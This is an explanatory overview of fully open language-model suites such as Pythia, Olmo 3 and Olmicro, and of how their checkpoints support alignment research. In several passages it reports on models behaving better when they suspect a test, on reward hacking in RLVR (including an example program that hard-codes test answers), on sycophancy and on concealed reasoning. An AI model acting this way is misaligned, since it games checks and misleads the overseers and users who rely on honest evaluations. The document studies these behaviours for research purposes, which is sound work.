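# Open model suites with released checkpoints as instruments for alignment science

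## What a fully open model suite is and why alignment researchers use one

A fully open model suite is a family of language models that its developer publishes along with their training text, their training code, and copies of the models saved at many points during training. Most developers publish much less. Some release only the finished model, and the companies with the strongest models generally offer only a service that answers questions.

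Alignment science studies whether AI systems do what their developers and users want, and what has gone wrong when they don't. The cause is often in training. A model that cheats on programming tasks might have learned to do so from web pages, from example answers it was later trained to imitate, or by stumbling on cheating and being rewarded for it. It is hard to tell which happened from the finished model alone. With a fully open suite, a researcher can search the saved copies of the model for the point where the cheating begins, check what the model was training on at that point, and rerun that stretch of training without the suspect data.

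### How a language model is made

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that start out random and that training adjusts a little at a time. A "7B" model has seven billion of them. The training program periodically saves all the weights to disk, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Checkpoints let developers resume a run after a crash instead of starting over. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM360* that checkpoints also let other people continue training from the middle of a run, especially if they include the optimizer state, the running averages that the training algorithm uses to set the size of its next adjustment.

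Olmo 3, a suite from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example. Its first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token in general text. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources including web pages, academic papers and code. Midtraining continues the same task on a smaller, more selective dataset, here 100 billion tokens with a lot of mathematics, code and question answering. This stage can still change a model a lot. During it, the 7B model's average score on a group of mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.5 to 59.8. A short extra stage then trains the model to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant.

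Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. The Olmo 3 reasoning models, which reason step by step before answering, trained on about 2.3 million of these examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. The Olmo 3 reasoning models trained on 200,000 such pairs.

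In the last stage, the model writes its own answers and a program scores them. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). An older method scored answers with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. For a mathematics problem, Olmo 3's checker compares the answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0. For a programming problem, it runs the code on test cases. Open-ended conversation has no such check, so Ettinger and colleagues used another language model to grade those answers. These rewards are verifiable only in a loose sense.

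Training the first 32B reasoning model from start to finish took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost at $2.75 million. Most academic groups can't spend that much on one experiment, but they can often afford to restart from a released checkpoint and redo the last few percent of training.

### What each degree of openness lets an outsider find out

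Some models, while reasoning about a request, remark that it looks like a test, typically in words such as "This appears to be a test." *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) calls this verbalized evaluation awareness. It worries alignment researchers because a safety test should predict how a model behaves in ordinary use, and a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, cite an earlier study by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, in which models refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in answers that contained such a remark than in answers that didn't. Part of that gap may come from the prompts, since those that look most like tests are often also those that any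 model would refuse.

Some models are available only through an API, which accepts text and returns text. An outsider studying this behaviour in such a model can do little more than count the remarks, if the company shows the model's reasoning at all, and reword the prompts to see what triggers them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed more than 250 papers that relied on access to model weights and more than 130 that used closed models. Of the eight kinds of research use it identified, only prompting did not require access to the weights, and the papers on closed models did almost nothing else.

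With an open-weight model, whose final weights anyone can download, researchers can also study what happens inside the model when it makes the remark. They have found that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can separate test-like from ordinary contexts, and that altering this activity changes how often the model complies with harmful requests. By contrast, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which deleting or inserting the written remark had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The remark may thus be more a symptom than a cause. But none of these experiments can show where the behaviour came from. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026), James Landay, who directs that institute, complains that weights alone don't reveal what a model was trained on or why it behaves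 as it does. He calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it doesn't make a model open.

Bharadwaj and Kirk could investigate where the remark came from because Olmo 3 is fully open. They started with two versions of its 32B reasoning model that share a base model and all their post-training data. The later version had about three more weeks of RLVR and made the remark roughly twice as often, so they ran the same 444 safety prompts through checkpoints from every stage. At the end of pretraining, only about 1.2% of the model's chains of reasoning contained the remark. The rate was already high during SFT, dropped sharply after DPO, and climbed again through RLVR. They then checked the SFT data, where DeepSeek-R1, another company's model, had written the example answers to 6,735 safety prompts. Of those answers, 21% contained such a remark, so Olmo 3 had at least partly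 copied it.

Nobody could have learned that from the final weights. Another outside group, cbai-eval-awareness, has since published *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, a set of checkpoints from a rerun of the first 100 steps of SFT with the data in its original order. It is for anyone who needs a closer look at this stage than Ai2's own checkpoints give. The same approach can be used to study more than test awareness. *Where does hint following and concealment arise* compares Olmo 3 after pretraining, SFT, DPO and RLVR to see which stages make a model's written reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer.

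Even fully open releases can have gaps. Bharadwaj and Kirk could not examine the answers that Olmo 3 wrote during RLVR because Ai2 did not release them. The counts also depend on which judge scores the outputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used automatic judges to score the same Olmo 3 outputs, and on the post-trained models the judges agreed only 37 to 47% of the time, barely better than chance. A rise across checkpoints measured by one judge is therefore easier to believe than any single percentage.

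*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) defines a more formal scale. Its middle class requires the full training code but no datasets, and its top class, Open Science, adds the raw training data and the checkpoints. "Fully open" here roughly means this top class. Data and code are each of limited use without the other. Liu and colleagues note that Meta disclosed the data mixture of its LLaMA model but not its processing or training code, and that models trained on an open reconstruction of the data still did not match LLaMA's benchmark results.

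### Memorization, fine-tuning and reward hacking

Much of the alignment research on open suites concerns three things, the first of which is memorization, a model's retention of particular training text. If a model is given the opening lines of a software licence and produces the next few lines word for word, it has memorized them, and it could do the same with somebody's private letter. Under the usual test, a string is (*k*, *ℓ*)-memorized if a prompt of *k* tokens from the training data makes the model produce the following *ℓ* tokens correctly. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) set both numbers to 32 in *Pythia*, a choice they call largely arbitrary. When the training data is public, a researcher can run this test on all of it.

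Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, narrower dataset. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical questions so that it answers them in the right style. Alignment researchers worry about side effects. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that produce the model's behaviour everywhere else, so training on a narrow task can also change the model's behaviour on other tasks in ways nobody intended.

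Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Take a programming problem on which the reward is 1 if the code passes every test. A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers gets full marks and solves nothing. The arithmetic of RLVR shows how such a trick takes hold. In Olmo 3's version the model writes a group of answers to one prompt, and each answer's advantage, which sets how strongly training encourages or discourages it, is its reward minus the group's average:

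*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

Suppose one answer in eight uses the trick and the other seven fail honestly. The average reward is 1/8, so the trick gets an advantage of +7/8 and each honest failure gets −1/8, and the next update makes the trick more likely. If no answer uses the trick, all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the update reinforces nothing. A small model may therefore look honest only because it isn't capable enough to find the exploit.

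### Pythia and OLMo

Pythia set the pattern for these suites in 2023. Language models of several sizes already existed, but they were poorly suited to controlled experiments. For example, researchers had used the GPT-Neo models to study how memorization grows with size, but those models had trained on slightly different datasets and in different orders, so a difference between a small and a large model might have had nothing to do with size. Biderman and colleagues, most of them at the research group EleutherAI, built Pythia to avoid this problem. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. They trained the whole set twice, once on the original data and once with near-duplicate documents removed, for about 300 billion tokens per model. Each of the sixteen models comes with 154 checkpoints. Among the earlier suites they compared,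 GPT-Neo had the most, with 30, and BLOOM had 8. They also released a tool that shows exactly which text a model saw at each step.

In one of their own studies, they resumed training from a checkpoint 7% before the end, using the same data in the same order but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. The resulting models scored lower on tests of gender stereotyping. Since only the pronouns differed from the original run, they caused the drop. Comparing two separately built models could not have supported that conclusion.

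By the end of 2023, according to Liu and colleagues, Pythia no longer reflected common practice because developers were training on more than a trillion tokens. Their own fully open 7B model, Amber, beat Pythia's 12B model on public benchmarks. Their survey of sixteen models also found that developers were disclosing less. The developers of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, BLOOM and Pythia had disclosed their code, data and checkpoints, whereas those of Mistral and Yi, later in 2023, disclosed none of these for pretraining.

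*Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024) described Ai2's first OLMo models, which went against that drift. They came only in 1B and 7B sizes, no bigger than Pythia, but they were trained on more data, at least 2 trillion tokens, and performed better. The 7B model averaged 69.3 on eight standard tasks, close to the 70.5 of Meta's Llama 2 at the same size and well above the 63.0 of Pythia's 6.9B model. Later OLMo generations passed Pythia in size, reaching 32B. Ai2 has also released small matched models in a range of sizes, as Pythia did. Its Olmicro suite, released in November 2026, has five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters and is meant to serve the same purpose as Pythia with more modern methods.

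### Three tests of transfer

Alignment researchers care most about the models that companies deploy, and the open suites differ from those in scale and training. The largest fully open models that Ettinger and colleagues compared with Olmo 3 have 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has forty times as many, 2.8 trillion, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that even the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by about four months on average since January 2026. Olmo 3 also learned much of its step-by-step reasoning from answers that other developers' models had written, and many of its remarks about being tested came from those answers. Bharadwaj and Kirk say that frontier models are trained quite differently and that their own analysis may not apply to them.

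A finding from an open suite has to pass three tests before it says much about deployed AI. The size test is whether the finding holds in larger models of the same suite. An early example of a result that depends on size comes from Pythia, where Biderman and colleagues tested whether a model answers questions better when the relevant terms occur more often in its training data. The link appeared in models of 2.8 billion parameters and up, but only after 65,000 training steps, or 45% of the way through training. It was largely absent in smaller models, and those below one billion parameters could hardly do the tasks. A researcher who had only the small models would have wrongly reported that frequency makes no difference.

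The family test checks whether the finding holds in models that another developer built from other data. For example, Ettinger and colleagues point to RLVR experiments on open-weight models in which spurious rewards improved benchmark scores as much as correct ones did. They suspect that the benchmark questions had leaked into the models' undisclosed training data. If so, the result reflects one family's data rather than reinforcement learning in general.

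The production test, which checks whether a finding holds in a company's own deployed or frontier model, matters most. Outsiders can seldom run it, though companies occasionally allow it. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports on research with OpenAI that compared an early and a late checkpoint from a large reinforcement learning run. Signs of test awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. The direction matches what Bharadwaj and Kirk found in Olmo 3, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to study the behaviour in small open models. But the match doesn't establish that the cause is the same, because OpenAI's training data is not public and nobody outside the company can rerun its training with something changed.

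## Choosing a suite

The choice of suite strongly affects what a researcher can find out, and no suite available in December 2026 works for every study. Pythia has the widest range of sizes but fails at simple mathematics. Olmo 3 covers every training stage but comes in only two sizes. The table lists the main candidates (B and T stand for billions and trillions).

| Suite | Sizes | Training tokens | Checkpoints | Stages covered | What is missing |
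|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | 300B | 154 per model, dense at the start, then every 1,000 steps | Pretraining | Later stages; mathematical ability |
| PolyPythias | Five, 14M to 410M | 300B | 154 per run, with nine extra seeds per size | Pretraining | Larger sizes; later stages |
| OLMo 2 | 1B, 7B, 13B, 32B | 4T to 6T | Thousands in all, some 1,000 steps apart | Pretraining to RLVR | Sizes below 1B; reasoning models |
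| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | 7B, 32B | Up to 5.9T, plus later stages | Some 1,000 steps apart | Pretraining to RLVR, in several branches | Small sizes; answers written during RLVR |
| Olmicro | Five, 275M to 2.7B | 623B to 5.27T, rising with size | 1,707 in all, mostly every 1,000 steps | Pretraining, midtraining, long context | Post-trained models and post-training code |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8B, 70B | About 15T for the first Apertus | Saved during pretraining | Pretraining to post-training | Small sizes |
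| Marin | 8B, 32B | About 13T and 6T | Saved during pretraining | Pretraining; SFT at 8B | Small sizes; a fixed recipe |
| LLM360 models | 7B (Amber) to 70B (K2-V2) | 1.3T for Amber | 360 for Amber | Varies by model | One recipe across sizes |
| SmolLM3 | 3B | 11.2T | Every 40,000 steps in pretraining | Pretraining to preference training | Other sizes; RLVR |
| Prelude 9B | 9B | About 10T | Some from before and after the final phase | Pretraining | Final-phase data; post-training |

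Another release, *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* (Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues, 2025), is useful for studying pretraining data because it includes models that differ only in their dataset. It covers one transformer design trained at four sizes, from 0.13B to 1.7B parameters, on eight datasets, with all intermediate checkpoints published.

### What each criterion decides

A range of sizes is useful only if the models differ in little besides size, and many good small models don't meet this condition. The small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models were trained partly by distillation, which means they learned to imitate a larger "teacher" model, so a difference between two sizes may come from the teacher rather than from size. Ai2 raises this problem when explaining why it built Olmicro, according to *Olmicro* (2026), a Korean PyTorch forum summary of the suite's technical report.

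Post-training checkpoints let a researcher identify which stage gave an assistant some behaviour. Olmo 3 is the strongest suite for this. Ettinger and colleagues released what they call a "model flow", meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to make or change the model. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) includes a diagram of the flow, which runs in one line to the base model and then splits. One branch produces Instruct, a chat model that answers quickly, and another produces Think, the reasoning model, each with its own SFT, DPO and RL. A separate branch, RL Zero, applies RL directly to the base model. If Instruct and Think of the same size behave differently, the cause must lie in post-training, because they share everything before it. The Olmo 3.1 update of December 2025 added a 32B Instruct model, the 32B Think model with the extended RL run, and longer RL Zero runs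 on code and mathematics at 7B.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change in training. Pythia has checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and each step covers only about 2 million tokens. For Olmo 3, *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used the checkpoint at step 0 and then the one at step 1,000, by which time the 7B model had trained on about 4 billion tokens. What a model learns in its first few hundred steps is therefore easier to date in Pythia. Ai2 partly filled this gap for OLMo 2 after the original 1B run by generating additional checkpoints every 1,000 steps for the first 37,000 steps (*Model Card for OLMo 2 1B Early Training Checkpoints*).

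A researcher can use the dataset to check whether a model was trained on a document, but needs the order of the data to know when. Pythia includes a tool that shows the data used at each training step, so a researcher can find the step that included the document and compare the checkpoints before and after it.

Data from a late phase can be especially important, but Prelude 9B was released without it. OpenEuroLLM, a European consortium, announced the model on 2 December 2026. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model’s training record* (2026) reports that the release included the data for the main training phase, but that the consortium was still preparing the data from the final phase, which covered about 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens. Outsiders can compare checkpoints from before and after the final phase, but they can't rerun it or trace a difference to its text. The text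 may not have caused the difference anyway, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell during the same phase. Nezhurina and colleagues saw benchmark scores jump when they lowered the learning rate over the last fifth of training without changing the dataset.

A researcher who wants to resume a training run needs the optimizer states as well as the weights. At common precisions, the weights of a 7B checkpoint take about 14 gigabytes, and the optimizer's running averages add roughly 56 more. Most researchers download models from Hugging Face, whose standard checkpoint format holds only weights. According to Ai2's *HuggingFace models*, part of the documentation for its training software, researchers cannot resume training from a checkpoint converted to that format. They can still start a modified branch from the weights with a fresh optimizer, but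 the unmodified branch they compare it with then needs a fresh optimizer too. Otherwise, the branches will differ in the restart as well as in the modification.

Rollouts, the answers a model writes during RL, are as informative about RL as the dataset is about pretraining. If a model learns to cheat during RLVR, the rollouts contain the first cheats that earned a reward. Without them, a researcher has to sample new answers from saved checkpoints and hope that a rare behaviour turns up. For a trick that appears in one answer out of a thousand, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires about 3,000 samples. The missing rollouts are Olmo 3's most serious gap for research on reward hacking.

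A model must also be able to do the task under study. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* points out that Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The same model gets less than 5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Pythia may know more than its MMLU score suggests, because a model's score can also depend on how familiar it is with multiple-choice questions. Nezhurina and colleagues trained two 1.7B models on a trillion tokens each. The one trained on filtered web text scored 24% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%, while the one trained on a dataset with many synthetic passages written like instructions scored 50%. Yet they scored 70% and 72% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense text completion. Nezhurina and colleagues attribute much of the MMLU difference to practice with the multiple-choice format. Lack of that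 practice doesn't explain Pythia's GSM8K score, since GSM8K requires the model to work out a number.

*Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) tested models on false belief tasks, which measure whether a model can predict what a character with mistaken information will think. It used OLMo 2 partly because the 13B model had been among the best of 41 open-weight models at these tasks. The study also included Pythia models of similar size, but these were trained on about a tenth as many tokens. If OLMo 2 does better than a Pythia model of the same size, the cause may be the amount of data, its quality or the design of the model.

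### Olmicro in detail

Ai2 released Olmicro, a suite of base models with 275M, 450M, 810M, 1.4B and 2.7B parameters, on 30 November 2026. Each model went through pretraining, 100 billion tokens of midtraining, and 100 billion tokens of long-context training. The last stage extended the amount of text the model can handle at once to 64,000 tokens, compared with 2,048 for Pythia. Ai2 saved checkpoints every 1,000 steps, except in the long-context stage of the four smaller models, where it saved them every 5,000. It also published the optimizer states, data, training code, logs and evaluation outputs. Pretraining the smallest model takes about a day on one machine with eight GPUs, so a university group could change something and repeat the whole run.

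Olmicro is convenient for branching because Ai2 lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of each stage and started the next from the weights alone, with a new optimizer. In Olmo 3, the optimizer state carries over between stages. Someone who wants to try a different midtraining mixture on Olmicro can start exactly as Ai2 did, or from any earlier pretraining checkpoint.

The models are good for their size. Ai2 reports that the 2.7B model averages 56.5 on Ai2's own benchmarks, against 56.7 for SmolLM3, which trained on more than twice as many tokens. The 2.7B model is weaker than Qwen2.5 3B and Falcon-H1 3B in mathematics and code, according to *Olmicro*.

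Pythia is still better than Olmicro for isolating the effect of model size, because its models all trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Ai2 gave each Olmicro model 2,000 tokens of pretraining per parameter, excluding the parameters that represent the vocabulary. That is about 100 times the ratio usually recommended for getting the best model from a fixed computing budget. Pretraining therefore grows from 423 billion tokens for the smallest model (275M) to 5.07 trillion for the largest (2.7B). The two later stages stay the same length, so they make up 32% of the smallest model's training and under 4% of the largest's. If the finished 2.7B model behaves differently from the finished 275M model, the cause may be its size, its twelve times as much pretraining text, or its much smaller share of selected data. Using the 2.7B model's checkpoint at 423 billion tokens equalizes the amount of text,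 but its learning rate has not yet fallen to zero at that point, whereas the small model's has.

Olmicro also differs in architecture. In an ordinary transformer, every attention layer can access earlier tokens directly, but only one in five Olmicro layers can. The rest are Gated DeltaNet layers, which compress earlier tokens into a fixed-size summary and update it with each new token. This saves memory on long inputs but may limit comparison with ordinary transformers. A method that traces which earlier tokens a model attended to works directly on only six of the 2.7B model's 30 layers. Copying a passage from earlier in the prompt may also work differently when most layers keep only a summary of it. If a result from Pythia doesn't appear in Olmicro, the architecture is one of several possible reasons.

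Two larger Ai2 models, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo Hybrid 7B, can help narrow this down. They are largely comparable, but Olmo Hybrid has Gated DeltaNet layers where Olmo 3 has layers that attend only to recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid has checkpoints from all three stages of base-model training, and Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* explains how to load each one by stage and step. If an effect found in Olmicro also appears in both 7B models, the hybrid design probably isn't responsible. Ai2 also published shorter Olmicro experiments that compare architectures under matched conditions. The hybrid design is not always a drawback. Other developers have adopted similar designs, including in the Qwen3.5 models, and Olmicro may be a better guide than Pythia to how those models will behave.

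### Three example studies

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether larger models retain a passage longer after training on it only once. The researcher needs the exact training text, its order, frequent checkpoints, and models of several sizes trained on the same text. The models need little ability, since the usual test is only to have them continue a passage. Pythia meets all of these needs, and its second set of models, trained on deduplicated text, helps show how much the result depends on repetition. PolyPythias can show how much the results vary by chance, though only for models up to 410M parameters. Olmicro is a sensible second suite, because its largest model trained on more than 17 times as many tokens as Pythia's and could show whether the result holds after much longer training. Apertus would be a poor choice because its developer, the Swiss AI Initiative, used techniques intended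 to prevent memorization, so a low rate of memorization might reflect those techniques. A researcher who wants to control how often a passage appears could use Hubble, whose developers inserted chosen texts into the training data.

A study of post-training, such as a test of whether SFT or DPO makes a model more willing to agree with a user who is wrong, needs the model as it stood after each stage and the data for that stage. The order of the pretraining data hardly matters. Olmo 3 is the natural starting point, especially since a researcher can test both its Instruct and Think models. OLMo 2 is better for the size test because models from each stage are available at four sizes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used the base, SFT, DPO and final versions of OLMo 2 at 1B, 7B, 13B and 32B, of Olmo 3 at 7B, and of Olmo 3.1 at 32B. It also included Tülu 3 8B, which Ai2 made by applying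 its own post-training to Meta's Llama 3.1. This helps with the family test, since an effect that appears in both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3 is unlikely to depend on Ai2's pretraining data, but the test is only partial because Ai2 did the post-training in every case.

Fewer checkpoints are available within a post-training stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* lists the released checkpoints for OLMo 2 7B Instruct as steps 60, 120, 180, 240, 300 and 360, plus the final model. These presumably come from the RL stage, since Ai2 published the SFT and DPO models separately. To locate a change more precisely than within 60 steps, a researcher has to rerun that part of training.

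For an RL study, the first criterion is the models' ability at the task, because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all receive the same reward. If a model solves 5% of problems on average, at least 66% of its groups of eight answers will contain no correct answer. Pythia is unsuitable for RL on mathematics because its models solve too few of the problems.

Olmo 3 RL Zero is the best choice for testing whether RL by itself can teach a model to exploit a faulty checker. The model skips SFT, so it can't have learned the trick from post-training examples. The trick may still appear in the pretraining or midtraining data, but that text is public and searchable. The 32B Think models are better for studying what a long RL run does to a model that already reasons well. However, they take a lot of compute to work with, and the missing rollouts make them harder to analyze.

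The 2.7B Olmicro model is a cheaper option. In Ai2's own post-training experiments, it reached 77.3% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 35% on AIME 2026, a much harder contest. These scores suggest that a small model can get enough answers right for RLVR to work. Ai2 released neither the post-trained models nor the code for those experiments, so a researcher would have to build the post-training setup first. That may still be worth the effort for a small group that wants to run many RL experiments.

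### Who will keep releasing suites

Research on post-training relies heavily on Ai2, and by June 2026 there were good reasons to doubt that it would build another large Olmo. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, had announced in March that he was leaving. Its board chair, Bill Hilf, said at the time that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit." GeekWire later counted at least ten former Ai2 staff at Microsoft, including the core of the Olmo team and Dirk Groeneveld, first author of the original OLMo paper. Ai2's main funder, the $3.1 billion Fund for Science and Technology, was replacing the institute's annual budget with grants for specific proposals. The Decoder reported that the fund favours applied AI over costly frontier model research.

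When Nathan Lambert, who organized the post-training work on Tülu 3, left Ai2, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he never managed to start another big post-training project after Olmo 3. He also thought fully open post-training recipes were about as far behind as they had ever been, and falling further behind.

Ai2 said its mission had not changed. According to GeekWire, Hilf said that the programs planned for 2026 were fully funded and that the departures did not affect a five-year, $152 million project backed by the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Ai2 brought that project's new computing cluster online in May. Iz Beltagy, who also co-wrote the original OLMo paper, had returned to lead the Olmo team's research. In Ai2's announcement, he listed larger pretraining runs and RL among the team's plans.

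Later releases make the more pessimistic forecasts look wrong. In August, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face was roughly tripling its storage to nearly two petabytes and lifting the usual download limits, which makes suites with many checkpoints easier to host and use. On 1 October, *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) presented new training software as one of the core systems behind "the next generation of Olmo". Olmicro came out two months later, the first of four releases that Ai2 planned for a single week.

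Lambert's narrower worry about post-training still looks justified. Olmicro includes no post-trained models, so researchers who study SFT, DPO or RLVR will probably rely on Olmo 3 for some time. The next Olmo may not be directly comparable to Olmo 3, which uses all its weights for every token. The new software is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network.

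Public institutions in Europe are a second source of model suites. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, develop Apertus with the national supercomputing centre, and Apertus 1.5 added reasoning and image input in 2026. OpenEuroLLM trained Prelude on Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy, and according to GeekRadar it plans to release a version trained to follow instructions.

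## Setting up a controlled comparison

A researcher might suspect that a model flatters its users because its training data included a few thousand particular forum posts. The ideal test would compare it with an otherwise identical model trained without those posts. Researchers can approximate this comparison in four ways, which range from using only existing models, which takes the least compute, to training both models from random weights, which takes the most.

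### Reading along saved checkpoints

The simplest design is to run one test on a series of checkpoints and plot the scores against the training step. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* used 27 Pythia checkpoints, spaced at doubling intervals early in training and every 10,000 steps later. Its Olmo 3 series also has extra checkpoints near the end of each stage. This spacing makes sense because models change fastest at the start of training, and the learning rate is lowest at the end.

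A series of checkpoints shows when the flattery appears, which can rule out a suspected cause. If the model already flattered users at step 20,000 and the posts first appeared in training at step 60,000, the posts didn't start it. But a rise just after step 60,000 would be weak evidence that the posts caused it, because neighbouring Pythia checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart and the posts would make up a tiny part of that text.

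The learning rate also changes from checkpoint to checkpoint. While it is high, each batch moves the weights a long way, partly at random. As it falls, this noise shrinks and the model improves, even on the same kind of data. A checkpoint from the middle of a run therefore usually scores worse than a model whose training was planned to end there. *ZEMA* (2026) compares two training algorithms over 3.2 billion tokens and includes this caveat about its results at 0.4 billion. Two runs on the same schedule can still be compared at the same step.

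In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model gains when the learning rate falls. They trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters and recorded the loss, which measures the error in predicting the next token, before and after the decay. Larger models gained more, and the gain tended to grow later in training. Earlier work had suggested that decay lowers the loss by a constant factor, which would have let researchers skip it and save a lot of compute. Because the gain depends on model size, comparing undecayed checkpoints of two sizes understates the larger model's lead. Flattery may not follow the loss, but if it changes just as the learning rate falls, the schedule is as plausible a cause as the data.

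The best remedy is to resume training from the checkpoint for a short run while lowering the learning rate. Some developers plan for this. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes holding the learning rate constant for most of training and lowering it only at the end, partly to make checkpoints at different token counts comparable. Another remedy, which needs no training, is to average the weights of several neighbouring checkpoints. In *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), averaged checkpoints performed about as well as a run with a faster decay, though averaging could not fully replace the decay.

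When the larger model has also trained on more text, as in Olmicro, a behaviour that depends only on the amount of text will look like an effect of size. In that case, the difference will shrink when the researcher compares the models at equal token counts. To match Olmicro's smallest model at 423 billion tokens, a researcher could restart the 2.7B model at about 338 billion and lower its learning rate over the next 85 billion. This follows Ajroldi and colleagues, who used the last 20% of each token budget for the decay. The decay takes about 1.6% of the compute of the full run.

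Pythia's models all trained on the same number of tokens, but even they differ in more than size. In the first release, three of the models used batches twice as large as the others, and the two largest finished with a learning rate of zero instead of a tenth of the peak. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to fix these differences. One inconsistency remains in the retrained suite, where the 6.9B and 12B models used a different method of setting the initial random weights. If a behaviour changes abruptly between 2.8B and 6.9B, the initialization is a possible cause.

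### Comparing successive stages

In the second design, the researcher tests the base model and then the models produced by SFT, DPO and RLVR. If flattery jumps between the SFT and DPO models, something in the DPO stage raised it. This narrows the search to one dataset and one method but can't separate their effects, because the data, training objective and learning rate all changed at once. The comparison also shows only what DPO does to a model that has already been through this particular SFT.

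Suites that arrange their stages differently help with both problems. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares the stages of OLMo 2 7B, Apertus 1.5 8B and Olmo 3 7B. OLMo 2 went through reinforcement learning after DPO, Apertus before DPO, and Olmo 3 RL Zero without any SFT. If the same change follows reinforcement learning in all three, it probably doesn't depend on what came earlier in post-training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) compares stages to study flattery, using 13 checkpoints from five lineages. Two of the lineages, Tülu 3 and Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct, start from the same 8B base model, so any difference between them must come from post-training.

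The researcher needs to know which model each stage started from. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, SFT for the Olmo 3 7B Instruct model started from a Think SFT checkpoint, although Ai2's diagram of Olmo 3 shows Instruct and Think splitting at the base model. That checkpoint had already been through 42,856 steps of SFT on the Think data, and the Instruct data accounts for only 3,252 more. The researcher should therefore compare Instruct SFT with the Think SFT checkpoint, because a comparison with the base model would credit the effects of both datasets to the Instruct data.

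When a stage has too few checkpoints, researchers can rerun it and save more. cbai-eval-awareness saved one every 25 steps in its rerun of early SFT for the 32B model. *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* offers 20 from a rerun of SFT for the 7B model. Its creators compared the rerun with Ai2's official model by having a language model judge the answers. That is a reasonable check of general quality, but equally good models can still differ in how much they flatter users, so anyone using a rerun should also test its final model and the official one for the behaviour under study.

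### Branching from a checkpoint

To test the effect of the forum posts with a branch, the researcher goes back to the last checkpoint before the model trained on them. One copy continues training on the original text, and another continues on the same text with the posts replaced. Both copies have the same history up to that checkpoint, so any difference between them comes from either the posts or chance.

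The best-known example is Pythia's pronoun experiment, which replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of the training data (21 billion tokens). Biderman and colleagues ran it on models of 70M, 410M, 1.4B and 6.9B parameters, all trained on deduplicated text, and restored the optimizer state along with the weights. For the 1.4B model, they also ran a longer version covering the last 21% (63 billion tokens).

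Two tests measured the effect of the swap. In an adapted version of WinoBias, the model chooses which pronoun fits an occupation in a sentence. The share of stereotyped choices fell at every model size, and the 6.9B model went from favouring stereotyped answers to favouring the opposite. CrowS-Pairs measures whether the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped of two sentences. Bias on this test also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. Performance on LAMBADA, a general test of word prediction, changed only slightly, so the swap had not simply damaged the models.

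The size of the effect is surprising given how late the change came. Pythia's learning rate follows a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak, so it was already at about 11% of the peak when the shorter branches began. The models had also already trained on the same passages with their original pronouns, because the deduplicated dataset has 207 billion tokens and the last 31% of training was a second pass through it.

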